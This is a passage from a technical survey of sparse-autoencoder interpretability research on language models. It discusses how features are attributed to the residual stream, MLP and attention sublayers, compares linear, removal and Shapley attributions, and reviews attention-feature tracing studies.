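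| Group | Best match only | Any of five |
|---|---|---|
| From RES | 35% | 34% |
| From MLP | 15% | 14% |
| From RES & MLP | 15% | 41% |
| From nowhere | 35% | 11% |

The combined group almost triples, while the two single-source groups hardly change. The sites are independent in this example, but a reader might conclude from this increase that the model relies heavily on interactions between the stream and the MLP.

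The published comparison covers only 175 tokens (five from each of 35 texts), but it is more reliable than most samples of that size because both methods classify the same activations. To help choose between the methods, researchers could report the shares for one to five candidates and repeat the count with random features that fire as often as the real ones. If the real candidates add many more active matches than the random features, the additional matches are probably meaningful.

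### One autoencoder for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on vectors from all layers. They treated each layer's vector as a separate training example, so a token in a 24-layer model supplied 24 examples. Each feature has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer, so there is no need to match features between layers.

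One option considered was to join a token's vectors from all layers into one long vector, but this would give each feature a single activation for the whole model and hide how it changes from layer to layer. All vectors were scaled to the same variance because the longer vectors of late layers would otherwise dominate training.

Most of the SAEs had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, with 32 active on each vector. Lawson and colleagues trained them on about a billion tokens from the Pile, mainly using Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The shared SAEs reconstructed the stream about as well as SAEs trained on single layers.

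Lawson and colleagues expected features to switch on at some layer and stay active in later ones. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers, but on a single short prompt about John and Mary going to a store, most were active at only one.

To measure this contrast, they treated the layer where a feature is active as a random variable L. For feature j on token t, the probability of layer l is that layer's share of the feature's total activation:

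P(L = l | j, t) = h_j(t, l) / Σ_l′ h_j(t, l′)

Here h_j(t, l) is the activation of feature j on token t at layer l. If the feature is active at only one layer on that token, the variance of L is zero. Every feature has equal weight, however often it fires, and within each feature, every token on which it is active has equal weight.

The variance over all features and tokens splits into two parts:

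Var(L) = E[Var(L | J)] + Var(E[L | J])

J is a randomly chosen feature. The first part is the average spread of a single feature over the layers, and the second is the difference between features that are mainly active early and those that are mainly active late. The first part splits again, with T a random token on which the feature is active:

E[Var(L | J)] = E[Var(L | J, T)] + E[Var(E[L | J, T] | J)]

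The first term on the right is the feature's spread over layers on a single token. The second is how much its average layer varies from token to token.

The average variance across layers for a single feature, E[Var(L | J)], was 54 to 88 percent of the total variance, and this share broadly increased with model size. When the token was also fixed, the average variance, E[Var(L | J, T)], was only about 1 to 10 percent as large as for a single feature. Features therefore appeared spread over layers mostly because they were active at different layers on different tokens.

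Pooling tokens can make a feature look persistent across layers when it is active at only one layer on each token. Suppose one feature is active with equal strength at all of layers 6 to 10 whenever it appears. Another is active at only one of those layers on each token, with each layer equally likely. When all tokens are pooled, both features have 20 percent of their activation at each layer, and the variance of that distribution over layers is 2. On a single token, the variance is still 2 for the first feature but 0 for the second.

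This is a problem for the direction test, because training a dictionary pools tokens in the same way. Similar directions in the dictionaries for layers 6 and 7 may mean that a feature passes from one layer to the next, or that it is active at layer 6 on some tokens and at layer 7 on others. Necessity and the other co-activation measures compare the layers token by token, so they can distinguish these cases.

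The low single-token figure is consistent with features usually lasting for several layers. Variance grows with the square of distance, so a moderately long run of layers can account for only a small share of it. Suppose a feature in a 24-layer model is spread about evenly over all layers when tokens are pooled, which gives a variance of (24² − 1)/12, or about 48. If the feature stays active for six adjacent layers on each token, the single-token variance is (6² − 1)/12, or about 2.9. That is 6 percent of the pooled variance, well within the published range.

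The activation maps for the single prompt are more direct evidence of short runs, but they cover only one prompt. Counting the layers at which each feature is active would avoid the problem with squared distances. Lawson and colleagues tried such a count on pooled tokens, including a layer if the feature fired there on at least 10,000 of 10 million tokens, and found that the result depended heavily on this threshold.

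The SAE may also make features seem to disappear too early. The stream's vectors grow from layer to layer, but they are scaled to a standard size before entering the SAE. If a vector's length doubles while a feature's contribution stays the same, that contribution halves after scaling. The feature may then fall out of the 32 highest scores even though nothing has removed it from the stream.

Using the tuned lens to correct for drift in the model's coordinates partly closed the gap between pooled and single-token results. The spread of individual features fell to between 37 and 41 percent of the total variance, and the single-token share rose.

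### A sampling protocol

A better study would take two samples from the same large collection of text. For the first, researchers would choose tokens at random and classify every active feature, as Laptev and colleagues did. For the second, they would classify up to 100 activations of each feature in the dictionary, taken from as many different texts as possible. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have about 100 activations in 10 million tokens. For the 26 residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B, the second sample would require at most about 43 million classifications, compared with roughly nine million in the original experiment. The researchers should also report how many features had too few activations to classify, because leaving them out makes the dictionary's features look more common, and perhaps more often inherited, than they are.

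Suppose feature i fires at rate r_i, and a fraction g_i of its activations belong to a given group. In a dictionary of F features, the group's two shares are:

share of activations = Σ r_i g_i / Σ r_i

share of features = Σ g_i / F

In the example with ten common inherited features and 990 rare created ones, these formulas give inherited shares of 50 percent and 1 percent. Because g_i can be any fraction between 0 and 1, a feature that is inherited on some tokens and created on others contributes to both groups.

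Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole texts, because activations within a text aren't independent. A page about physics may activate the same physics features on all five of its sampled tokens. For a dataset of 250 texts, the researchers would draw 250 texts with replacement, keep all the activations from each text together, and recalculate the shares. They would repeat this 1,000 times and report the range of the middle 95 percent of the results, separately for each dataset.

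Correlation among activations from the same text can make the margin of error much larger. In one of Laptev and colleagues' datasets, 250 texts with five tokens each and about 70 active features per token give 87,500 activations at each layer. If these were independent, a share of 30 percent would have a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. If group membership has a correlation of 0.1 within each text, the 87,500 activations give only as much information as about 2,400 independent ones, and the margin is 1.8 points.

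Researchers already use bootstrap intervals, which come from this kind of resampling, to compare sublayers. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) examined 240 examples in two models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer of interest, attention increased the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a representation uses, by 5.4 percent on average (interval 1.3 to 10.6 percent). The MLP reduced it by 6.6 percent (interval 1.7 to 12.9 percent). The two sublayers have opposite effects, but the intervals are too wide to show which effect is larger. Since each example went through both models, resampling should keep its two results together.

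Researchers should report both shares side by side, each with its interval. If the shares differ widely, researchers can group the features by firing rate and report the origins for each group, which would show whether a few features that fire very often cause the difference.

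## Can a feature's activation be divided between the residual stream and the sublayers?

Matching features and counting co-activations both require a dictionary at every possible source. The contribution test requires only the target's encoder direction e and offset b, because the target's pre-activation splits along the layer equation:

p = e · r_(L−1) + e · a + e · m + b

If e · m is 0.9 on some token, the MLP output added exactly 0.9 to the target's score on that token, regardless of what an SAE on the MLP would have found.

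*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of calculation direct feature attribution. The paper uses it mainly to divide the scores of attention features among heads and source tokens, but also applies it to the residual stream.

### Unrolling the stream

The first term can be divided further, because the earlier stream is itself a sum:

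e · r_(L−1) = e · x_0 + Σ_(l<L) (e · a_l + e · m_l)

Here x_0 is the token's embedding (plus a position vector in models such as GPT-2), and a_l and m_l are the attention and MLP outputs of an earlier layer l. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) writes the same sum with a separate term for each attention head. For a target after layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, whose layers are numbered from 0, the sum has 43 terms: the embedding, 41 earlier sublayer outputs (including layer 20's attention output), and layer 20's MLP output.

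"Inherited" then means that the embedding or an earlier sublayer supplied the score. For the invented target in the first section, the earlier stream contributed 1.5. That might consist of 0.3 from the embedding, 0.9 from the MLP in layer 3, 0.5 from attention in layer 9 and −0.2 from everything else. Most of the inherited score would then come from the MLP in layer 3.

Kissane and colleagues traced an attention feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 small back to a residual feature on the word "is" in the prompt "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The largest contributions to that residual feature's score were 3.14 from the MLP in layer 5, 2.61 from attention in layer 2 and 2.21 from attention in layer 3. All three sublayers are at least five layers before the attention sublayer that used the feature.

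The sum attributes the target's activation only to the sublayer that wrote directly in the target's direction. If layer 3 wrote something that the layer 5 MLP then converted into the target, the sum attributes that contribution entirely to layer 5. Kissane and colleagues can trace further back through attention by holding the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed, but their tool can't trace through an MLP, which is nonlinear. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. With attention patterns and normalisation scales frozen, each feature's pre-activation is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and reconstruction errors. The paper's graphs omit any influence a feature has by changing attention patterns.

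A researcher who does have a dictionary for a sublayer can also divide that sublayer's term among its features. For the MLP,

e · m = Σ_k f_k (e · d_k) + e · b_dec + e · ε

where f_k and d_k are the activation and decoder direction of MLP feature k, b_dec is that SAE's decoder offset and ε is its reconstruction error. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) builds circuits from sums of this kind. The last two terms show how much of the contribution belongs to no feature. In the "Dave" example, 0.79 of the 2.61 from layer 2's attention came from the SAE's constant offset. A large error term would mean that the sublayer's dictionary had missed the source.

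### Where the constants go

The formula is exact, but the percentages depend on how the constants are assigned. Many SAEs subtract a fixed vector c from the stream before encoding it. Suppose the stream's raw term is 2.0 and e · c is 0.5. If the subtraction is counted as part of the stream's term, the stream contributes 1.5 out of 2.6, or 58 percent. If the subtraction is left in the offset, the stream contributes 2.0 out of the three sources' total of 3.1, or 65 percent, for the same SAE, token and score.

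Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope's weights in the second form. Adding e · b_dec to the published encoder offset converts them back to the first form. A study can use either form, so it should state which one it used.

Subtracting each source's average changes the division more. Suppose that on an average token the stream contributes 1.2 to the target's score, attention 0.1 and the MLP 0. On this token they contribute 1.5, 0.2 and 0.9, which exceed their averages by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. The MLP now accounts for 69 percent of the difference and the stream for 23 percent. These differences show why the feature fires on this token and not on most others, whereas the raw contributions show what the score is made of. The differences are often more interesting, because a constant contribution from the stream reveals little about the feature's content.

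The stream can also contain one very large component that has little to do with most features. In many models, early MLPs write "massive activations", which are extreme values in a few dimensions on a few tokens (often the first). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured this effect in the middle layers of ten models, where a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the stream's variance, including 78 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 97 percent in GPT-2. Even a slight overlap between a target's encoder and that direction can produce a large term. If the overlap is 0.02 and the stream extends 500 units along the direction, the term is 10, five times the threshold in the running example.

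Delisle and Tan did not study feature origins, but their remedy carries over. They remove the dominant direction v before training an SAE and add it back afterwards. The stream's contribution splits in the same way:

e · r = (e · v)(v · r) + e · (r − (v · r) v)

where v has length 1. Reporting the first part separately would keep it from inflating the inherited share. Leaving out the first token is simpler but doesn't always work. It reduced the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 percent.

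### Rescaling, thresholds and cancelling terms

The terms are no longer independent when an SAE centres each vector and divides it by its length, as the SAEs of Gao and colleagues do. Suppose e · x is 26 for a centred vector x of length 10, which gives a score of 2.6. If the MLP then adds a vector m of length 8.3 at right angles to both e and x, its term e · m is zero, but the total length rises to 13 and the score falls by almost a quarter, to 2.0.

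Freezing the length at its final value, as Ameisen and colleagues do with the model's normalisation, makes the terms add up again but hides this effect. Gemma Scope avoids the problem because it divided all vectors at a site by the same constant during training. The problem would return with the SAEs in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which can score features by cosine. They have this option because ordinary scores grow with a vector's length, so long vectors can displace shorter ones that fit a feature better in a batch-wide top-k ranking.

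The activation rule causes a different difficulty, because the formula divides the score rather than the activation. With contributions of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the target feature scores 1.9 and stays inactive, but the formula still gives linear shares of 79, 11 and 11 percent. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that under a top-k rule, the activation is linear in the contributions only if the feature is selected. Selection depends on the scores of competing features, which the sum does not include.

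Percentages also become hard to interpret when terms have opposite signs. If the stream contributes 5.0, attention −0.5 and the MLP −1.9, the total is again 2.6, and the shares are 192, −19 and −73 percent.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that one attention head in layer 0 of a four-layer transformer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until layer 2. There, six of the eight heads together cancel about 91 percent of it by writing in the opposite direction. Most of this cancellation disappeared when the researchers stopped those heads from reading the first head's output through their value inputs.

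They then measured how much each head seemed to contribute to the model's choice between its two most likely next tokens. The contributions of the first head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. In four prompts where the first head appeared to favour the right answer, feeding that head unrelated text did not change its apparent contribution.

This study concerned predictions, but a feature's encoder takes the same kind of dot product with the stream. Unrolling the stream could therefore produce a large positive term from layer 0 and a large negative one from layer 2 for a feature that neither layer really affects. In the undivided term e · r_(L−1), the two would already cancel. A finer division can be more misleading than a coarse one, so it is safer to add the terms of a writer and its erasers together before interpreting any of them.

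### Three ways to divide 2.6

An activation that depends on a threshold can be divided in several reasonable ways, even with no cancellation and an offset of zero. Linear shares, calculated by dividing each term by the total, measure how much of the score each source supplied. In the first section's example, they are 58 percent for the stream, 8 percent for attention and 35 percent for the MLP.

Removal takes out one term at a time and keeps the other two fixed. Taking out either the stream or the MLP switches the target off, which lowers its activation by 2.6, while taking out attention lowers it by only 0.2. The losses add up to 5.4, more than twice the original activation. Removal tests whether the target would still have fired without a given source, and since two sources can both be necessary, the losses can't be treated as shares of the activation.

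*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) gives a small example of a removal-type measure. It patches individual attention heads in a maze-solving transformer, replacing part of the computation, and records how SAE features for maze connections change. Each head's largest effect is set to 100 percent, so the percentages compare one head's effects on different features and don't show how much each head contributes to a given feature.

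The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, does produce shares that add up. It introduces the sources one at a time, credits each with the change in activation when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. With three sources there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Stream's credit | Attention's credit | MLP's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| stream, attention, MLP | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
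| stream, MLP, attention | 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| attention, stream, MLP | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| attention, MLP, stream | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP, stream, attention | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| MLP, attention, stream | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.27 | 0.07 | 1.27 |

In the second row, for instance, the stream alone gives a score of 1.5, which is too low to activate the feature. Adding the MLP raises the score to 2.4, which exceeds the threshold, so the full 2.4 is attributed to the MLP. Attention then adds 0.2.

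The stream supplies much more of the score than the MLP, but each receives 49 percent because neither can activate the target without the other. The Shapley value divides the activation itself, including the effect of the threshold, so it changes with the SAE. If the threshold were 1.4, the stream could activate the target alone, and the credits would be 2.05 for the stream, 0.10 for attention and 0.45 for the MLP, while the linear shares would stay the same.

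The model adds these vectors only in the order shown in the first row. That row attributes the whole activation to the MLP, because the MLP's output pushes the score over the threshold. This is a reasonable way to identify which step switched the feature on, but it poorly describes where the feature's direction came from.

Removal and the Shapley value also depend on what replaces a missing source, which was zero in the calculations above. If we instead use the averages from the earlier example, replacing the stream's 1.5 with its average of 1.2 leaves a score of 2.3, and the target still fires. The MLP's average is zero, so replacing its 0.9 still switches the target off. With this baseline, the MLP is necessary for the target to fire, but the stream is not.

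For fixed vectors and a known threshold, all of these results follow from the three linear terms, their averages and the offset, so publishing those numbers would let readers apply whichever rule suits their question. The Shapley value takes far more computation after unrolling, because 43 terms have almost 9 trillion possible combinations. Researchers would have to estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders.

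### Encoding the stream with and without the MLP

A related measure runs the target's SAE twice. Droste and colleagues encode the stream after the layer, then encode it again with the MLP's output subtracted, and take the difference for each feature:

Δz = z(r_L) − z(r_L − m)

Droste and colleagues use Δz, the target's activation with the MLP minus its activation without it, to help select candidates for their ranking of feature combinations. In the running example, the target's activation is 2.6 with the MLP and 0 without it, so Δz is 2.6 although the MLP's linear term is only 0.9. If the stream had contributed 2.1 instead of 1.5, the target would have been active both times, at 3.2 and 2.3, and Δz would have been 0.9. With a fixed threshold, Δz equals the linear term whenever the feature is active both with and without the MLP. Droste and colleagues' Pythia SAEs use TopK, so a feature can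 also have a nonzero Δz because the MLP changed other features' scores.

Because both encodings use the same dictionary, the feature has the same encoder direction, offset and threshold each time. It doesn't have to be matched to one of 16,000 features in another SAE, and a difference in threshold between two SAEs can't make an old feature look new. Subtracting m also gives exactly the stream that the MLP received, so nothing later in the layer needs recomputing. Subtracting a from r_L is less faithful, because the model computed the remaining MLP output from an input that included a.

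Subtracting the MLP's output can mislead because the SAE was trained only on vectors that include it. Its offsets and thresholds therefore suit vectors that contain whatever the MLP usually adds. If the MLP adds 0.3 to a feature's score on every token, subtracting its output lowers the score by 0.3 each time, which alone may switch the feature off. Subtracting only the MLP's deviation from its average output would avoid this particular problem.

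The altered vector is probably more unusual at some layers than at others. One sublayer's output is typically small compared with the stream, so removing it is often a mild change, but the early MLPs that write massive activations are an exception. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* tried to correct for drift between layers, which should matter less between two points within one layer. Researchers could check by comparing the SAE's reconstruction error on the stream with and without the MLP's output. If the error is much larger without it, the feature activations computed without it are unreliable.

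### Shares across a whole dictionary

No published study seems to report linear, removal or Shapley shares for a whole dictionary. Kissane and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues divide scores on individual prompts. Droste and colleagues calculate Δz over millions of tokens, but they publish results for combinations of features rather than shares for each target.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* covers whole dictionaries, using a measure related to the embedding term of the unrolled sum. It compares every feature's encoder direction with the model's token embeddings and counts the features that respond to a coherent group of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, these features are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. This suggests that the embedding's direct contribution matters mainly in early layers, but the count doesn't measure the size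 of that contribution, which also depends on the other terms. In Gemma 2, the count rises again in late layers. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to predict them, so the late rise may come from features that help predict the next token.

The missing study would take fairly little computation: encoding r_(L−1), a and m separately, without the offset or threshold, takes about three times as much as encoding r_L once. Gemma Scope's residual SAEs would be enough for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Running the study on the 5,000 tokens that Laptev and colleagues used would show how many of their "From nowhere" activations got most of their score from the earlier stream. It would also test whether attention contributes as little in Gemma as their count suggests, without relying on the attention SAEs, which they doubt.

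## Do attention sublayers create features or move them between tokens?

A feature that attention copies from an earlier token still counts as created at the receiving token, so Laptev and colleagues' "From ATT" group includes both copied features and features that were not active on any token until attention produced them. Telling them apart requires looking at the residual stream on other tokens as well as the current one. If attention copied a feature, it was computed earlier, perhaps by an MLP several layers back on a different token.

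### A linear mixture with non-linear weights

For the current token t, each attention head h gives every token j up to and including t a weight A^h_(t,j). One head's weights add up to 1. The sublayer's output is

a_t = Σ_h Σ_(j≤t) A^h_(t,j) W_O^h v^h_j, where v^h_j = W_V^h x_j

Here x_j is the normalised stream at token j, v^h_j is that token's value vector for head h, and W_O^h maps the result back into the residual stream. With the weights fixed, the output is a linear mixture of value vectors, so a target's attention term splits exactly among heads and source tokens:

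e · a_t = Σ_h Σ_(j≤t) A^h_(t,j) (e · W_O^h v^h_j)

In models that rescale the attention output, such as Gemma 2, the scale also has to stay fixed.

The weights themselves are not linear. Each head computes an attention score q_j for every token and turns the scores into weights:

q_j = (W_Q^h x_t) · (W_K^h x_j) / √d

A^h_(t,j) = exp(q_j) / Σ_(k≤t) exp(q_k)

W_Q^h x_t is the current token's query, W_K^h x_j is the source token's key, and d is the number of dimensions in each. The weights add up to 1, so one token's weight can increase only if the total weight on the others decreases.

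Suppose a target that predicts the word "English" has a threshold of 2.0, and one head supplies its whole score. If exp(q) is 8 for the word "Vancouver" and totals 2 for all other tokens, "Vancouver" has a weight of 0.8. It would contribute 3.0 at full weight, so it contributes 2.4 and the target fires. Now add "Montreal", with an exp(q) of 10 and a value vector that contributes nothing to the target. The weight on "Vancouver" falls to 8/20, or 0.4, and its contribution falls to 1.2, which is below the threshold. The linear split assigns 1.2 to "Vancouver" and nothing to "Montreal", even though adding "Montreal" made the target inactive.

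In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of suppression in GPT-2 small. In over a fourth of first-layer attention features, they found a distractor that attracts more attention than the feature's usual source and also directly lowers the feature's activation. They trained a separate SAE on each head's output and tried to predict 100 features per head from pairs of earlier features. For example, one first-layer feature responds to "then" when "If" came earlier. About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in higher layers. The test used each feature's 100 strongest activations and 100 cases where it was silent, so it shows little about weak activations.

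### Tracing a feature to a head and a source token

Much of this work uses a method from Kissane and colleagues, who trained SAEs on attention in every layer of GPT-2 small and in one layer each of Gemma 2B and GELU-2L, a two-layer model. Their SAEs take as input the heads' outputs before the matrix W_O, joined into one vector [z_1, z_2, …], where z_h = Σ_j A^h_(t,j) v^h_j. In GPT-2 small, 3 to 21 features were active on an average token, depending on the layer. Two raters found a clear explanation for about 80 percent of the features they sampled.

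Since each head has its own part of the input vector, a feature's decoder direction d_i and encoder direction e_i both divide into one slice per head. The lengths of the decoder slices give an attribution that needs no text:

share of head h = ‖d_(i,h)‖ / Σ_g ‖d_(i,g)‖

The encoder slices divide the feature's pre-activation on a particular token, first by head and then by source token:

p_i = Σ_h e_(i,h) · z_h + b_i

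e_(i,h) · z_h = Σ_j A^h_(t,j) (e_(i,h) · v^h_j)

The decoder shares are the same every time the feature fires and only roughly indicate how strongly each head writes it. The encoder split is exact for the given weights and can change from token to token.

Kissane and colleagues then repeat the split through earlier layers. They pick the source token with the largest contribution, split its value vector into contributions from the residual-stream features active there, and split each of those into contributions from earlier sublayers. They split an earlier attention output into its own SAE features and restart the process from one of them. In the text "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", a layer 3 attention feature on "She" traces back to the token "anda", where two residual-stream features contribute, one for names ending in "anda" and one for "Amanda".

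The "Dave" example shows that attention can move information in stages. At the end of "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", the token "is" contributes 0.52 to the layer 10 feature, while "Dave" contributes only 0.11. One of the layer 2 attention features on "is" responds to words that follow "Dave", so the name reached the end of the sentence partly through "is". However, this path accounts for little of the activation, because the residual feature that Kissane and colleagues traced supplies only 0.06 of the 0.52, compared with 0.13 from the reconstruction error at that token.

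### Induction and context features

Kissane and colleagues found three families of features in all the models they studied. Induction features predict that a sequence from earlier in the text will repeat. Local context features are active for a short stretch with a clear end, such as a question beginning with "Which". High-level context features, such as one for text about pets, can stay active for most of a passage.

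Their main example is an induction feature for "board" in GELU-2L. If "board" followed "black" earlier in the text, the feature fires the next time "black" appears. It did not fire on "chalk" in a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard, where the model confidently predicted "board" although the word had not appeared earlier. It did fire when "chalk board" appeared earlier in the sentence, so the feature represents a repeated sequence and not just any prediction of "board".

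Over 10 million tokens, one head explained 94 percent of the variance in the heads' contributions to this feature. For activations above 5, earlier "board" tokens explained over 99.9 percent of the variance among source tokens. Removing the feature made the model's predictions worse, and 82 percent of that effect occurred where "board" was the correct next token.

The same head supplied at least 60 percent of the decoder share for 586 features. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 control features. The family makes up about 5 percent of the features in use in that dictionary.

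The context features also depend on specific earlier words. For activations above 2, "Which" tokens explained over 95 percent of the variance in the question feature, and words such as "dog" and "canine" explained over 90 percent in the pets feature. In both cases attention spreads information from one word to later tokens, but what that information represents changes from the word's identity to the kind of sentence or text containing it.

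Not every attention feature fits this pattern. A layer 9 feature in GPT-2 small predicts "half" in phrases such as "three and a half". This seems to require detecting a number and the word "and" together, which Kissane and colleagues would have expected an MLP to do.

### Is "board comes next" moved or created?

In the induction feature for "board", attention has moved the word from an earlier token and changed what it means. On the earlier token, the stream represents that the current word is "board", while the induction feature represents that "board" comes next.

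A simple test could distinguish features that attention creates from those it moves. One can split the target's attention term by source token, then run the target's encoder on the stream at the main source token, before the layer. If the target is already active there, attention moved it; if not, attention created it from other features. The "board" feature would probably count as created, because models rarely predict "board" right after "board". If the main source is the current token, nothing moved between tokens. *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports some attention features of this local kind.

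More direct evidence that attention changes features comes from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how features in one layer influence those in the next. Each influence is the sum of an attention part, an MLP part and a part that stays in the residual stream. For a source feature with activation f_s and decoder direction d_s, and a target with f_t and d_t, head h contributes

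f_s f_t (d_t · W_O^h W_V^h d_s) A^h_(t,s)

The calculation thus separates the three possible origins, but only on individual prompts. The researchers describe several cases in which attention heads connect different features:

| Text | Feature at the source token | Feature at the receiving token |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt Sally" | "Aunt" | the last token was "Aunt" |
| "Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" | "Sally" | say "Sally" |
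| "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") | small | large |
| "The color of a banana is yellow?" | banana, general nouns | plausible property of a thing |

None of these heads copies a feature unchanged. The first two changes are modest, because a person could recover the original word from the new feature. In the French example the meaning reverses, and in the banana example the new meaning depends on a comparison between two words.

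Other studies also found attention heads that turn a feature for a token into one that predicts that token. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that performs a loose kind of induction on rhymes. On the second part of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". It then turns the line-break feature into one that predicts a line break, as in ordinary induction. The flexible part is the choice of source token, which the head selects by sound.

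### Features that emerge from the choice of token

The banana example is the clearest case of attention creating a feature. When the colour is "yellow", one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" and produces the "plausible property" feature. When it is "red", another set attends to "banana" and produces a feature for statements that don't fit together. Which heads attend depends on whether the colour matches the fruit. The slight differences between the features on "banana" in the two texts don't explain the different outputs.

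Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one, only where these heads compute their queries. This changed the heads' attention and switched the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. It is unclear which kinds of properties these heads can compare and exactly which features on the source token they convert.

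To explain a choice of token, researchers can write the attention score as a sum over pairs of features:

q_j = Σ_i Σ_k f_i(x_t) f_k(x_j) (W_Q^h d_i) · (W_K^h d_k) / √d + terms for offsets and errors

Each term in the sum pairs a feature on the current token with one on the source token. Kissane and colleagues used such a sum to study a head in GPT-2 small that helps choose the right name in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to". Eight pairs explained 62 percent of the variance in the head's attention scores over 100 sentences. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

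In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important pair consists of features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature on "Sally", but only in the attention scores of selected heads, so the heads could still copy the same content. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. A linear split of the "say Sally" feature would attribute it to the "Sally" token but would not show that the aunt-or-uncle feature was necessary.

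The pairs explain an attention score but not the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find which other tokens affect the weight most.

### One feature, several heads

Most attention heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several roles, so they probably can't be divided neatly into heads that move features and heads that create them. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads by reading the ten features with the highest decoder share for each. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that at least 90 percent of heads have several unrelated roles. The figure falls to about 85 percent if the eight heads with just one or two exceptions are also counted as having a single role. It also depends on how broadly a role is defined. The ten features of one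 layer 5 head all track context, but the head counted as having several roles because some of the contexts were unrelated.

A removal experiment on another head supports the general finding, since that head mattered more than any other in layer 10 both for copying digits and for completing web addresses. Luger and colleagues similarly found a Claude 3.5 Haiku head with three separate roles: it links the two parts of a year, links the parts of long words, and helps measure the width of a line.

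Features can also depend on several heads, as the "Which" feature does on three. Jermyn and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 features that move between tokens using mixtures of the model's attention patterns. When they limited each feature to one head, the network typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports weak evidence that heads attending to the previous token carry different parts of its content.

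*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention sublayer with thousands of small units that each write in a single direction. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace a layer's 12 heads, and 64 are active on each token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, and 128 are active on each token. Around a quarter of the units do work that several of the original heads shared.

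In Llama, these units show how attention can move a number in pieces. For "36 + 62 =", three units bring information about 36 to the final token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. If no single feature stands for 36, the question of whether attention moved "the 36 feature" has no clear answer.

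The units are about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In 24 automated comparisons on Pythia, they scored higher in 6, lower in 3 and about the same in 15. However, most of the units are inactive. They are also not fully independent, because groups of them share the weights that determine where they attend.

In February 2026, the same team announced on OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium* software page a way to combine these units with MLP transcoders, so that sparse components replace both sublayers. Users can apply this method to Qwen3-1.7B in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, which shows the two kinds of units separately.

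*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a different approach, retraining GPT-2 itself to use fewer attention connections. Across ten examples, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90 percent of the measured influence in the retrained model than in the original. The retrained model's features are easier to trace, but they may not have the same origins as those in the original GPT-2.

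### Features that direct attention

Some features matter mainly because they affect where later heads attend. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, first released in January 2026, looks for such features using only weights. It multiplies each residual feature's decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices, then calculates how strongly every feature would attend to every other. It calls a feature a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten other features receive over 95 percent of its attention. A feature is a "key hub" if the ten features that attend to it most give it over 25 percent of their attention on average.

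The researchers removed query specialists and key hubs on the text that activated each one most, and compared the effect with that of removing an ordinary feature of similar size on the same token. Across models and layers, the median change in attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs. Some of these ratios may be so high because the ordinary features had almost no effect. Attention scores calculated from the weights were generally largest in the middle layers of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

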